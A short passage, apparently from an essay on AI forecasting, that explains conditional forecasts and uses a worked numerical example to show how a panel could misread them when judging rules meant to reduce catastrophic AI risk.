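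A panel would also want to know how a policy would change the risk. That requires a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The people Astral Codex Ten spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still not as good as top superforecasters.

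Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a panel that treats it as an estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development is on a dangerous path, and that governments would introduce strict rules 80% of the time on that path, because accidents would alarm them, but only 10% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the rules would halve the risk of catastrophe, from 10% to 5% on the dangerous path and from 0.2% to 0.1% on the safer one. A correct forecast would put the risk at 3.4% if governments introduce the rules and 0.7% if they don't, because governments would mostly introduce them when AI was already dangerous. A panel that took the difference between those figures as the effect of the rules would reject them, even though they would halve the risk on either path.
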